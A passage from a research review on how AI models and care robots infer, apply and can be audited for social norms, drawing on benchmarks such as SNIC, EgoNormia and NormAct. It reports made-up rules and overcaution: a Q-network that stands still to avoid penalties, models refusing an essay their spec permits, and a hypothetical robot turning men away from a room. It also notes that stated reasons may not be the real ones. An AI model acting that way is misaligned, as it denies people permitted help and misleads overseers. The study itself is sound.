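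The Q-network did so badly partly because it learned to avoid penalties by standing still. One version completed its task every time when there were no penalties for collisions and violations, but with penalties it spent more than half its steps waiting and never moved in about a fifth of episodes. Its input includes the red crosses, but it isn't designed to treat them as evidence about a rule, so its failure doesn't show how a method built to infer norms would perform. The benchmark paper cites Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's Bayesian rule induction but doesn't test it.

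A Bayesian learner with the 50 norms as its list of candidates would probably do very well. For example, three of the six access norms about doors require everyone to leave by a particular door (left, bottom or right), and the other three forbid one of those doors. If an agent leaves by the left door and nothing happens, the norm can't forbid the left door or require another one, which leaves three of the six. If another agent leaves by the bottom door and gets a red cross, the norm must either require the left door or forbid the bottom one. If a third then leaves by the right door without punishment, the norm must forbid the bottom door.

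Once the learner had identified the norm, a simple planning program could handle the rest. In the café, that program never failed when it had the true norm.

That would be an unfair comparison, because a learner with the list only has to choose among 50 norms. The language models had to come up with the rule themselves, and almost anything in the picture could have been relevant, including colours, distances and the timing of moves. Sol's mistaken rule about staying six squares away from other groups isn't on the list, so a learner with the list could never have considered it. Nobody would have such a list for a real home.

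A fair comparison would test coming up with possible rules separately from weighing the evidence for them. One condition would give the same 50 norms to the Bayesian learner and to a strong language model. If the language model still did worse, the problem would be how it uses the evidence. If it did equally well, its earlier difficulty would have been in coming up with the right rule. The list-choosing exercise was a start, but the researchers report results only for the small model they trained.

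In the other condition, neither would get the list. The Bayesian learner would have to build its candidates from general concepts such as squares, doors, colours and turns. Even if it considered only rectangular forbidden areas, it would have 7,920 candidates on the café's 11-by-15 grid. Alternatively, it could use Bayes' rule to weigh candidates proposed by a language model. If that combination did better than the same language model alone, it would be direct evidence that the dedicated calculation is still useful.

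The researchers would also need to make the sanctions less reliable. In the café, a red cross follows every violation, so a program can eliminate candidate rules by logic alone, as in the example with the doors. In a care home, the same program would permanently reject the true rule the first time someone broke it and nobody noticed. A Bayesian learner can allow for missed sanctions, though someone would first have to extend Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's version to use sanctions. The comparison would better show which method could cope with a real common room if some violations went unmarked or the red cross appeared several steps late.

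## Familiar norms in situations the training text does not cover

A care robot will often have to apply a familiar norm in a situation that nobody has written about. For example, the training text of every large language model includes descriptions of people queuing, but a robot in a common room has to recognise that three residents standing at odd angles near the snack trolley are in a queue, and then go to the end of it.

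It can get this wrong in two ways. It may mistake the queue for residents chatting and walk past them, failing to recognise that the norm applies. Or it may recognise the queue and go to the front anyway, because someone sent it for a biscuit and that is the quickest way to get one. Norm inference can help only with the first mistake. That mistake caused most failures in the simulated café, where GPT-5.6 Sol rarely failed once Li and colleagues had told it the norm. With familiar norms, the second mistake is more common than that result suggests.

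### Requests that depend on a norm

Some requests make sense only to a listener who knows the relevant norm. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab et al., 2026) gives the example of someone in a shared kitchen who asks for a mug when there is one clean mug nearby and two with old coffee in them. Someone about to have a drink wants the clean one, but someone washing up wants the dirty ones.

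The researchers built a test called SNIC from 9,000 requests like this, each set in a short written scene. They began with 120 scenes written by hand and asked 210 people which object the speaker meant. They kept the 51 scenes in which the object that fitted the norm was the most common answer or tied for it. A program then varied the objects and settings to produce the rest.

Twelve models chose the right object 44% of the time on average when given each scene in both English and a formal notation. When the researchers also listed the norms behind the test, the average rose to 71%, and the best model, GPT-4.1, rose from 59.6% to 99.6%. Abrams and colleagues conclude that models don't know implicit norms well but can follow them when the norms are stated.

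The evidence for the first part of that conclusion is weak, because people didn't agree on the answers either. Across the 51 original scenes, participants chose only the expected object in half of their responses, and chose it along with other objects in another third. Without the list, the eleven models averaged 53% on the same scenes. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since people could tick several objects, but they don't show that models know less than people. GPT-4.1 may have known that people drink from clean mugs, but not realised that the researchers wanted it to choose on that basis. The list would then have helped partly by indicating which answers the researchers expected.

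Nobody needs a norm-learning method to produce a list like SNIC's, which has seven norms and two rules for conflicts between them. A member of staff could write all nine in a few minutes.

### Recognising norms in pictures and video

A robot has to recognise norms from what it sees rather than from a written description. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) tested whether models still recognise familiar norms in pictures. They chose five norms, including knocking before entering and keeping one's place in a line. For each norm, GPT-4o wrote six stories in which someone kept or broke it and others praised, advised, scolded or ignored them, then drew each story as a four-panel comic. Five models answered eight questions about each version, such as what the norm was and whether anyone scolded the violator. They were right 95.3% of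 the time for the text and 83.6% for the comics.

The second figure is less impressive than it sounds because six of the eight questions are yes-or-no, and the stories' design makes "no" the right answer in 25 of 36 cases. A model that correctly named the norm and the person it applied to, then answered "no" to everything else, would have scored 77%. Llama 4 Maverick, the weakest model, scored 76.7% on the comics, though GPT-4o scored 92.5%. The models struggled most with stories in which someone scolds bystanders for letting a violation pass.

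Video of real life is harder for models. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) has 1,853 multiple-choice questions about first-person recordings of everyday activities. The model chooses an action and then a reason for it. In one question, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and the model has to weigh helping against staying safe. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both the action and the reason right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. The best score on a subset of 200 verified questions was 58%. Rezaei and colleagues examined the models' reasoning on 100 tasks and attributed more than 70% of the errors to faulty reasoning about norms and less than 25% to misreading the video.

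Those models are now more than a year old, and some of their answers may have been wrongly marked as errors. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *NoRA* that people often disagreed with EgoNormia's official answers, mainly because the answers neglected safety and coordination. In a scene with a lawnmower, for instance, the official answer was about clearing up later and ignored the immediate danger.

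They therefore had twelve newer models propose their own actions and support each with visible facts and reasons. The models often proposed a plausible action and identified relevant facts, but they missed other reasonable actions and gave the wrong reasons for the ones they chose. The right answer was also less definite than a multiple-choice test implies. Agreement between two people annotating the same clips was 0.81 on which actions were reasonable but only 0.61 on which one to take.

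*EgoGapBench* (2026) reports another weakness, found in a pilot study that added an answer option to 543 EgoNormia questions. When the option described an action that appears in the video, GPT-4o and a Gemini model chose it often enough to lower their accuracy sharply. Adding an unrelated action did not cause a similar drop. A robot with the same weakness might see a resident taking a biscuit and take one too.

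Stored examples help somewhat. Rezaei and colleagues wrote a program that finds the five solved EgoNormia questions most like the current one and adds them to the prompt. With these examples, GPT-4o got both the action and the reason right on 49.2% of questions, up from 39.8%. Five random examples raised the score only to 41.3%. For the choice of action alone, though, random examples produced about two-thirds as much gain as similar ones, so seeing how such questions work accounted for much of that benefit.

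### From answering to acting

All these tests evaluate a model's answers, but a model that answers well may still violate norms when it acts. CASA, a 2024 study of web agents, reported that models showed much less awareness of social norms when shopping or browsing forums for a user than when answering questions.

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in simulated homes and streets. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each received 550 scenes from the viewpoint of an agent with an ordinary goal, such as collecting a toy bear from a delivery point. The models chose from a fixed set of actions, which included walking to an object, speaking to someone and waiting. The agent could reach every goal by following a norm or by breaking it, and the instruction didn't mention the norm.

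The models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7% and did both in 20.3%. A general reminder, such as "Please follow traffic rules", raised the rate of doing both to 34.5%, and stating the exact rule raised it to 50.6%.

The effect of the reminder is the best evidence of a gap between knowing a norm and acting on it. The reminder doesn't include the rule, so the improvement must come from knowledge that the models already had and weren't using. Zhao and colleagues didn't ask the same models whether actions such as pushing in would be acceptable, which would have measured the gap directly.

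Queues show how wide the gap may be. Chowdhury and colleagues tested older models, which answered most questions about queues correctly. In NormAct, newer models joined the queue properly in 9.3% of trials, and in only 32.0% when the instruction told them not to cut in line. But NormAct also requires the agent to find the end of the queue. A model that knew it should wait but stood in the wrong place would fail, and norm learning would not correct that error.

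The scores for some other tasks may also understate how well the models have learned norms. When the goal was to eat some bread, no model washed the dish afterwards without being told to. The models may have ended their plans after the eating step because the instruction asked for nothing more. Leaving dishes dirty would still be a failure in a care robot, but it doesn't necessarily show that the model hasn't learned the norm of washing up.

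Zhao and colleagues used a classifier to sort the failures by cause. Without any hint, the models failed to identify the norm in 47.3% of all trials. Stating the rule cut this to 12.5%, but trials in which the model sacrificed either the goal or the norm for the other rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. In one task, a lost agent has to ask for directions without interrupting a conversation. Stating the rule in this task raised compliance from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share of trials in which the agent both complied and asked someone fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. A robot that knew every norm would probably still fail in about half the trials, as these models did when told the rule.

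The researchers also compared several kinds of help for one model, Gemini 3 Pro. The table shows the percentage of scenes in which it succeeded.

| Added to the instruction | Reached goal | Followed norm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.6 | 21.6 | 19.5 |
| Five entries from NormBank | 83.6 | 24.5 | 23.1 |
| General reminder | 78.9 | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| Hint from a trained model | 74.2 | 50.2 | 46.0 |
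| Description of relevant facts | 67.5 | 67.1 | 50.2 |
| The exact rule | 74.9 | 70.4 | 59.6 |

The entries retrieved from NormBank made almost no difference, presumably because Gemini had already learned most of what they contained and its difficulty was in identifying which norm mattered in a given scene. However, Zhao and colleagues didn't check whether the entries were relevant, so a better search might have helped more.

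The hint came from NormPredictor, a small model trained on pictures paired with descriptions of the relevant facts and norm. It identified the right norm in 67.3% of scenes. This dedicated method works, but its hints did little better than the general reminder, which requires no training. The reminder had an advantage, though, because a person had chosen a suitable one for each type of task. A robot that moves between a kitchen, a corridor and a bedroom would have to choose its own reminder, and NormPredictor is a first attempt to automate that choice.

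Describing the relevant facts worked even better, but some of the descriptions also reminded the agent to think about what it should do. For example, when the agent was looking for a ball in a friend's house, the description included the fact that the ball was in someone else's bedroom and an instruction to consider whether the agent should go in.

### When a rule may be broken

A robot that reliably joins the end of the queue will sometimes be wrong to do so. Suppose a resident with diabetes starts to shake, and a nurse sends the robot to the trolley for juice. The robot should go straight to the front, but if a visitor wants juice because he is in a hurry, it should wait. The same rule applies in both cases, and whether to make an exception depends on how much harm the wait would do, how long the others would be held up and whether they would mind if they knew why. If the robot only wants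 a napkin from the far end of the trolley, it takes nobody's turn, so it may not be jumping the queue at all.

*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin et al., 2022) collected people's judgements of when someone may break a familiar rule, such as the one against cutting in line, and tested whether language models could predict them. Its method prompted a model to consider what the rule was for and who would be better or worse off before it answered.

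Learning from behaviour handles exceptions badly. Suppose the robot assigns 99% probability to a rule that everyone must join the end of the queue, and then the shaking resident goes to the front and nobody objects. If the robot considers only a strict rule or no rule, and treats this event as 50 times as likely without a rule, its confidence in the rule falls to 66%, even though everyone in the room still accepts the norm. Adding a rule with a medical exception to its list of candidates would prevent this, but someone would have to think of that exception, and also of the one involving the napkin. NormBank's format has the same limit, because workers can attach only the conditions they foresee.

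Later tests approach this problem but don't test it directly. EgoNormia deliberately includes conflicts between norms, such as between safety and helpfulness. Rezaei and colleagues found that ranking norms wrongly made up a larger share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's errors than of GPT-4o's, and a still larger share of people's. As models improve, conflicts may therefore account for more of their remaining errors, and people disagree about conflicts too. In SNIC's two kinds of conflict, participants chose only the expected object in 37% and 31% of responses. NormAct counts going to the front of the queue as a violation, so it can't give credit for a justified exception.

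None of these three tests keeps a rule fixed while varying the reason for breaking it, as the juice example does. A test that did this should also compare the model's answers with the range of people's judgements, since a single official answer would hide disagreement among them.

Norm inference is unlikely to help much here, because the robot already knows the rule and emergencies are too rare for it to learn every exception by watching. A pretrained model's general knowledge of illness and inconvenience looks more useful. It might also help to store each rule with its purpose, so that the entry for the queue includes the reason people take turns, which is to keep the wait fair. The model could then reason from that purpose in cases nobody listed, but it would still have to weigh the purpose against a resident's health.

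### Norms that change, and norms for robots

A model's knowledge of a familiar norm can also go out of date. Eriksson and colleagues found that everyday norms have become more permissive, so a model trained on old text should tend to be too strict. The models in the comparison of 90 societies rated behaviour as less acceptable than people did, although later training that makes models cautious could have the same effect. If norms change gradually, a developer can correct for much of the change by training on newer text or running another survey.

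Norms can change overnight, as when a home decides during a flu outbreak that visitors should stop shaking hands. If the manager announces the change, the robot needs only a line in its instructions. But if people simply start drawing back when a visitor offers a hand, the robot has to infer the change from their reactions, even though it learned in pretraining that refusing a handshake is rude. SNIC, EgoNormia and NormAct all keep their norms fixed, so they don't show whether a model would detect such a change.

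Text is an even poorer guide to norms about robots themselves. When the robot fetches snacks for three residents, it is unclear whether it should take one place in the queue or three, or perhaps let everyone else go first because it doesn't get hungry or tired. Few people have lived with such a robot, and those who have may not yet agree on how it should behave.

Researchers have mostly used human norms instead. NormAct tells its agent that it is hungry, thirsty or out shopping with a tired grandparent, and tests whether it behaves as a considerate person would. A real robot doesn't need to sit, so offering the last free seat to the grandparent wouldn't show that it was considerate. In SNIC, the 210 participants read about people making requests of a robot, but in the expanded scenes one person asks another. This difference doesn't matter if people expect the same behavior from robots and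 humans, but the researchers didn't test whether they do.

Rezaei and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 11 questions based on videos from a robot's point of view. It got both the action and the reason right on one question, or on five with retrieved examples. People got eight right. The researchers made the questions deliberately hard, and 11 is too few to show whether norms for robots are less settled than norms for people.

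A robot can't rely on existing text for these norms, so the case for learning from the community is stronger than it is for norms about clean mugs or queues. But the robot can't learn what residents expect of it by watching them queue. It would have to join the queue and see who objects, or the staff could ask the residents beforehand and write down their answers.

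## Can people inspect and correct the norms a model uses?

Having the residents' answers in writing would also help the staff notice when the robot has learned a rule wrongly. Suppose a sewing group of eight women has met in the home's quiet room every afternoon for a month, and the robot has seen only women go in. One afternoon a male visitor opens the door, someone inside calls "Not now, please", and he leaves. The actual norm is that nobody interrupts the group, but the robot infers that men may not enter the room and starts steering male residents and visitors to the lounge.

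Whether people can put this right depends on whether they can read the norm the robot is using, check that this norm drives its behaviour, and change it, and on whether the men it turns away can contest it. A robot can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another, though people often call all four "auditability".

The answers also depend on where the norm is stored. The robot's software may keep it in a list and check that list before acting. Without a list, people may still be able to learn the norm by asking the language model. Or the norm may exist only in the model's weights, for instance because the supplier trained the model further on recordings from the home.

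| | Stored rule | Norm the model states when asked | Norm held only in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Yes, if the list is short enough | Yes, but the answer may depend on the question | No, testers have to infer it from behaviour |
| Check that it drives behaviour | Remove the entry and see what changes | Vary the situation and compare with the statement | Vary the situation |
| Change | Edit the entry | Add an instruction | Add an instruction or retrain |
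| Contest | Dispute the entry and the evidence for it | Dispute a reason that may not be the real one | Dispute the decision |

### Reading and testing a stored rule

A manager would probably recognize the entry "Men may not enter the quiet room" as a mistake if she saw it, but she would first have to find it in the list. Only about a third of the norms that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner had accepted by the end were real. If the robot inferred 300 rules at that rate, she would have to delete about 200. An entry may also mix a real norm with irrelevant habits, as some modules' descriptions did in the debating community.

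Finding the entry doesn't show that it affects what the robot does. The language model may have inferred the same norm from a month of observations in its input, in which case the robot would turn men away even without the list. The manager can test this by removing the entry and asking a male nurse to walk up to the door. If the robot still sends him to the lounge, something other than the entry is the cause.

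The robot can also relearn a rule that the manager has deleted. Suppose deletion resets the rule's probability to 5%, and half the people entering the room would be men if no rule existed. Each woman who goes in then doubles the odds that the rule exists. Eight women raise its probability to 93%, so the sewing group could restore the rule in an afternoon. The manager would do better to enter a correction that the robot can't overturn by watching, such as "Anyone may use the quiet room, but don't interrupt the sewing group."

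### Recovering a norm from outside

If a norm exists only in a model's weights, an auditor can ask the model many slightly different questions and infer the norm from its answers. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) did this for norms about helping in 21 models.

Their method comes from research on indirect reciprocity, in which people help others partly because it earns them a good reputation, and a good reputation brings help from strangers. In each prompt, one person either helps another or refuses. The prompt also tells the model whether it previously thought the person who needed help was good or bad. The model then has to call the first person "good" or "bad". A norm is a list of four probabilities:

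*d* = (*d*(good, helped), *d*(good, refused), *d*(bad, helped), *d*(bad, refused)).

The last of these is the probability that the model approves of someone who refused to help a person with a bad reputation. Pires and colleagues combined five templates, nine contexts and 240 ordered pairs of names with the two actions and two reputations to make 43,200 prompts. Each probability is the share of valid answers that were "good" in the quarter of the prompts with that action and reputation. The table shows the results for some of the models alongside four norms that researchers had already studied in theory.

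| | Helped a good person | Refused a good person | Helped a bad person | Refused a bad person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Score | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Simple Standing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shunning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stern Judging | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
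| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Grok 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.51 |

Nearly all the models approved of helping a good person and disapproved of refusing to help one. They disagreed about how to treat people with bad reputations. Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly ignored the reputation and judged the action, while Llama 3.3 70B usually disapproved of helping a bad person and approved of refusing. In most families, newer and larger models moved from Image Score towards Simple Standing, but the larger Gemma 2 model was much stricter than the smaller one. The norms of a developer's earlier model therefore don't reliably predict those of its next one.

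Pires and colleagues then simulated populations of 100 agents who all followed the same norm. When the agents agreed on each other's reputations, they cooperated in about 96% of interactions under Stern Judging and 51% under Image Score. When they formed their own views, norms close to Image Score still sustained some cooperation, but cooperation under Llama 3.3's norm fell to almost nothing. So an auditor who has measured a norm exactly may still need to know a good deal about the community to judge whether the norm is good.

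The four numbers are averages, so a model may follow a rule that its number doesn't show. Pires and colleagues set the models to always give their most probable answer, so Grok 2's 0.51 means that it approved in about half the prompts, depending on the names, context or phrasing, and not that it answered at random. Across all the models, changing the sex or apparent region of the people moved the probabilities by up to almost 10 percentage points. For instance, models were more lenient towards a woman who refused to help a man than towards a man who refused to help a woman. Context had a larger effect, and models were far less likely to approve of refusing to help a bad person when the request was concrete and its costs were stated.

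An auditor could look for the quiet-room rule in the same way, by asking the robot about every combination of ten rooms, two sexes, four roles and three times of day. That makes 240 questions, and the answers about one room would differ sharply between men and women. But this works only if the auditor thinks of varying the person's sex. An auditor who asked only whether "a visitor" may go in might find nothing wrong. Neither an outside audit nor a Bayesian learner can find a rule that nobody listed as a possibility.

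Another problem is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Microsoft's Phi-4 often declined to judge, especially when someone had refused to help, and the researchers left those cases out. Suppose a model declines 50 of 100 questions and answers "good" to 31 of the rest. Its recorded probability of answering "good" is 0.62, but it could have been anywhere from 0.31 to 0.81 if the model had answered every question. The models also judged only other people's conduct, and what a model does can differ a lot from its answers. All 21 models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are out of date, but the method would work on any model that answers questions.

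### How much the wording matters

Pires and colleagues averaged answers over many phrasings, but a manager who asks the robot a single question might get a different answer by rewording it.

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested whether models' moral verdicts change when the same conflict is described differently. They took 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and had a language model rewrite them without changing the conflict. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then judged who was at fault. Small edits, such as changing the weather, changed 7.5% of the verdicts. That is hardly more than noise, because 4% to 13% of verdicts changed when the models were given the same text again. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3% of the verdicts.

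The format of the question mattered even more. In a smaller sample, two ways of asking for a labelled verdict produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time. When the researchers also let the models answer freely, all three verdicts matched in 35.7% of cases. Both figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the sample had equal numbers of each kind of verdict, including "no one at fault", the least stable kind. Another model also sorted the free answers into categories, and two people who checked its sorting agreed with each other on only 66% of the answers.

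Some of the changes may also be reasonable. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that people's moral judgements shift too, for example with how close the people involved are or how vividly someone describes the outcome. Someone who hears a story from one of the parties has reason to wonder what the other would say. But if the manager wants to know whether the robot will let a resident called Mr Novak into the quiet room, the answer shouldn't depend on whether she or Mr Novak asks.

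Elkins and Chun (2026) used a stricter test in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*. For each of 14 dilemmas, they asked 16 models whether they agreed that someone "should" do something, then whether they agreed that the person "should not". A model that agrees with both contradicts itself. Four small models with public weights appeared to favour the action 24% of the time with the first wording and 77% with the second. The second figure is inflated because it counts every rejection of "should not" as support for the action. People who read a sample of the answers found that this scoring had overstated support by 38%, but that the instability was real. The commercial models, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, were mostly steadier, though several still shifted substantially.

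A manager can use the same method by asking the robot whether Mr Novak may go into the quiet room and, separately, whether he must stay out. If it answers yes to both, she knows that its statements about the room are unreliable, but not what it will do at the door.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Suppose that whenever the manager asks why the robot turned Mr Novak away, it replies that the sewing group was meeting. That is a sensible reason, but it may have played no part in the robot's decision.

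A model's stated reasoning sometimes visibly contradicts its verdict, as it did in 13% of the answers that Elkins and Chun's readers checked. The reasoning in the other 87% wasn't necessarily faithful, because a reason can fit a verdict without having caused it. A person who turns someone away out of prejudice, for example, can usually think of a respectable explanation.

The manager can check the reason by asking Mr Novak to try the door on a morning when the room is empty, and asking a woman who isn't in the group to try it during a meeting. If the robot stops him and lets her in, the meeting wasn't the reason. Two trials are enough here because the two explanations imply opposite results. They wouldn't reveal a reason nobody suspected, such as his walking stick, since the woman probably wouldn't have one.

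Getting a model to reason before it answers may help, but the evidence is mixed. Elkins and Chun report that a version of Grok 4.1 that reasons first was 57% less sensitive to framing than the version that doesn't. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that explicit deliberation made verdicts only slightly more stable. Written reasoning also gives the manager more to read, and she would have to test it the same way as the short answer.

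Interpretability researchers look inside a model for the cause of its behaviour. They record the numbers the model computes as it processes a text, find a pattern that appears whenever a certain concept is involved, then alter the pattern to see whether the behaviour changes. Without altering it, they would know only that the pattern and the behaviour occur together. Such alterations can have side effects, as they did when Dang and colleagues shifted models towards particular cultures.

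A rule about one room in one building is much narrower than a cultural value and may be harder to isolate. The robot might turn men away from the quiet room by combining patterns for men, closed doors and polite refusals, all of which it needs for other purposes. Suppressing the pattern for men to correct the quiet-room rule might leave the robot unable to identify which residents use the men's bathroom.

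### Changing a norm without a list

Adding an instruction is the simplest way to change a norm in the weights, but it can have large side effects. Pires and colleagues tried four extra instructions on four models. When they told the models that the goal was to maximise cooperation, Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate of approval for people who refused to help someone with a bad reputation fell from 70% to 44%. Asking the models to imagine everyone judging as they did had little effect on some of them, but Llama 3.1 8B began to condemn almost everyone. Its rate of approval for people who helped someone with a good reputation fell from 85% to 2%.

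Those instructions were abstract, and "Men may use the quiet room" leaves much less to interpret. Models mostly obeyed specific house rules in Kim and colleagues' simulated household, even when the rules reversed a familiar custom. The manager should still check the robot's behaviour at other doors after adding the instruction, because the robot might treat it as an exception and act as if men need special permission to enter every other room.

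### Principles that developers write

Developers also publish explicit norms for how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The companies wrote these norms themselves instead of inferring them from a community's behaviour. Neither document covers the quiet room, but a developer's principles could affect whether the robot questions a rule that keeps men out.

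Anyone can read these documents, whereas the residents can't read a norm in the weights. Checking whether a model follows the documents is harder. In late 2025, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues tested OpenAI's document in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They describe it as the only detailed specification public at the time. Two of the five researchers worked at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

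The researchers took a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, paired them at random, and had language models write requests that put the two values in conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's computing costs. The researchers then looked for requests to which models gave very different responses, because they expected models to diverge where their instructions are unclear. Three models judged whether responses from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec.

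All five models failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, and on 5.1% of the requests where OpenAI's models disagreed most. Zhang and colleagues attribute many of these failures to faults in the document. For example, it tells models to assume that users have good intentions, but also to restrict risky information. When a researcher asks for something dangerous, a model breaks one of these principles whether it helps or refuses. Someone who reads only one of them would get a false idea of what the model will do.

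A failure by all five models doesn't prove that the document is at fault, because the models may share a defect. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec says that no topic is off limits. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a tension between principles, but the models could equally have broken a fairly clear rule. Every request was designed to create a conflict, so the percentages don't measure how often ordinary users encounter one.

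The judges' disagreements are a bigger problem for auditing a model against a written text. Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48.1% of the responses, while OpenAI's o3 found fault with 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5%. On average, two judges agreed about 72% of the time. Random flagging at the same rates would produce about 52% agreement, so the judges were only about two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response left them out. o3 accepted the response because it contained nothing false, but Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it, judging the omission of established science to be inaccurate. The document requires accuracy but doesn't specify whether an omission can violate that requirement.

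Such gaps also leave decisions to whoever uses the document to train the model. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that when principles conflict or are vague, the people and algorithms that rank a model's outputs have to decide between them. Part of the norm is therefore in the rankings, which the public can't read. As with a norm bank used for training, rewriting the document would not by itself change the model.

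Disagreement between models can help people correct written rules. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that runs models from several companies on the same conversations. The system traces each disagreement to a section of the rules and drafts an amendment, which a person accepts or rejects. It uses models from different companies because those from a single company tend to share biases and may interpret an ambiguous sentence the same way.

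### Contesting a rule

The manager may be satisfied with a rule that Mr Novak finds insulting. Mr Novak can contest it only if he learns that the robot applied a rule to him and someone with authority hears his objection.

In *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026), two multi-agent systems researchers ask what a software agent would need to take part in such a process. They divide the process into three phases, following research on public administration. First, the agent reports what it did. The other party then questions it, and the agent justifies its actions. Finally, the other party reaches a judgement and may demand a remedy.

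If the robot stores its rule explicitly, Mr Novak's complaint could be resolved quickly. The robot reports the entry and the evidence for it, which is a month of women going in and one man leaving after someone spoke to him. Mr Novak points out that the women were a sewing group. The manager corrects the entry, then searches the list for other rules that mention a person's sex, so that the same mistake doesn't affect others. Cranefield and Oren think accountability is useful for this sort of learning as well as for control. The complaint might also lead the home to decide something it had left vague, such as whether one group may occupy a shared room every afternoon.

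The process doesn't strictly require a stored rule. A robot without one could report that it had turned Mr Novak away, and the manager could tell it to stop. But they would be discussing a reason the model produced after the event, and they wouldn't learn from correcting one decision what else had followed from the same rule. Cranefield and Oren add that an agent that may have to explain itself must decide in advance what information to keep. A robot that saved only its final actions would have no record about the sewing group to show Mr Novak.

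The robot shouldn't judge complaints about itself. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models blamed a narrator more when the researchers added a sentence in which other people said the narrator had overreacted. If Mr Novak mentioned that his daughter thought he was making a fuss, the robot might reject a complaint that it would have accepted from a more confident resident on the same facts.

Zhi-Xuan, who helped build the Bayesian rule learner, makes a broader argument for explicit norms. Developers often train a model on people's rankings of its outputs, which reduces all faults to a single score. A low score might mean that an answer was rude, dangerous or dull, and people can't object to one of these judgements unless they know it was made. Zhi-Xuan proposes that the people affected by a system decide what role it should play and which norms go with that role. Mr Novak could then argue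 that keeping men out of rooms is not part of a care assistant's job, whatever the staff's ratings implied.

This argument is strongest where people disagree about what the norm should be. Few care home residents would want to attend a meeting about wiping up a spill, because they already agree that it should be done. The argument also assumes that the people affected can take part, and some residents can't. Publishing every rule could even harm a resident, for example if an entry revealed that she had asked not to see her son.

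### When a readable rule misleads

Suppose the manager hears Mr Novak's complaint and replaces the entry with "Don't disturb people in the quiet room." Everyone can read the new entry and thinks they know what it means, but the robot's behaviour still depends on how its language model interprets "disturb". With one model, the robot might let Mr Novak in if he is quiet. With another, it might keep everybody out while the room is in use, and he would still spend his afternoons in the lounge. The new entry could then make things worse, because it looks sensible and the manager would stop looking for the problem.

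*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) tested whether different models apply the same written principles in the same way. Each model judged which of two responses each principle favoured. Two models that agreed a principle applied often disagreed about which response it supported, and their votes matched 72.2% of the time overall. When one model was run twice, its votes matched 80.5% of the time. Much of the disagreement between models is therefore inconsistency that also appears when the same model is rerun, and changing the model adds about eight percentage points. A version of the principles meant to be less ambiguous did not make votes more consistent across models.

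As a result, an audit can become outdated even if nobody edits the list. If the supplier installs a new model, the rule about the quiet room will look the same but may work differently. The manager could guard against this by storing a few decided cases with each rule, for example that a resident may go in briefly to fetch her cardigan and that Mr Novak may read there during a meeting. The supplier could rerun these cases after every update. New staff could also learn from them what the rule means, which is not clear from its wording alone.

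Zhi-Xuan handles ambiguity by having the machine keep several interpretations of a rule, with a probability for each, and ask for clarification when those interpretations would lead to different actions. The robot might assign a 70% probability to the rule forbidding only noise and 30% to it forbidding going in at all. Both readings allow Mr Novak into an empty room, so the robot doesn't need to ask. If he wants to go in during a meeting, it should find out what the manager meant before turning him away again.

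This works only if the robot detects that the rule has more than one reading. If it finds only one meaning for "disturb", it won't ask. A second model from another company might interpret the word differently and so reveal the ambiguity, but models from different companies share many errors. If both had learned from the same novels that a man walking in on a sewing circle is always an interruption, their readings would match, and the manager would learn of the problem only if Mr Novak reported it.
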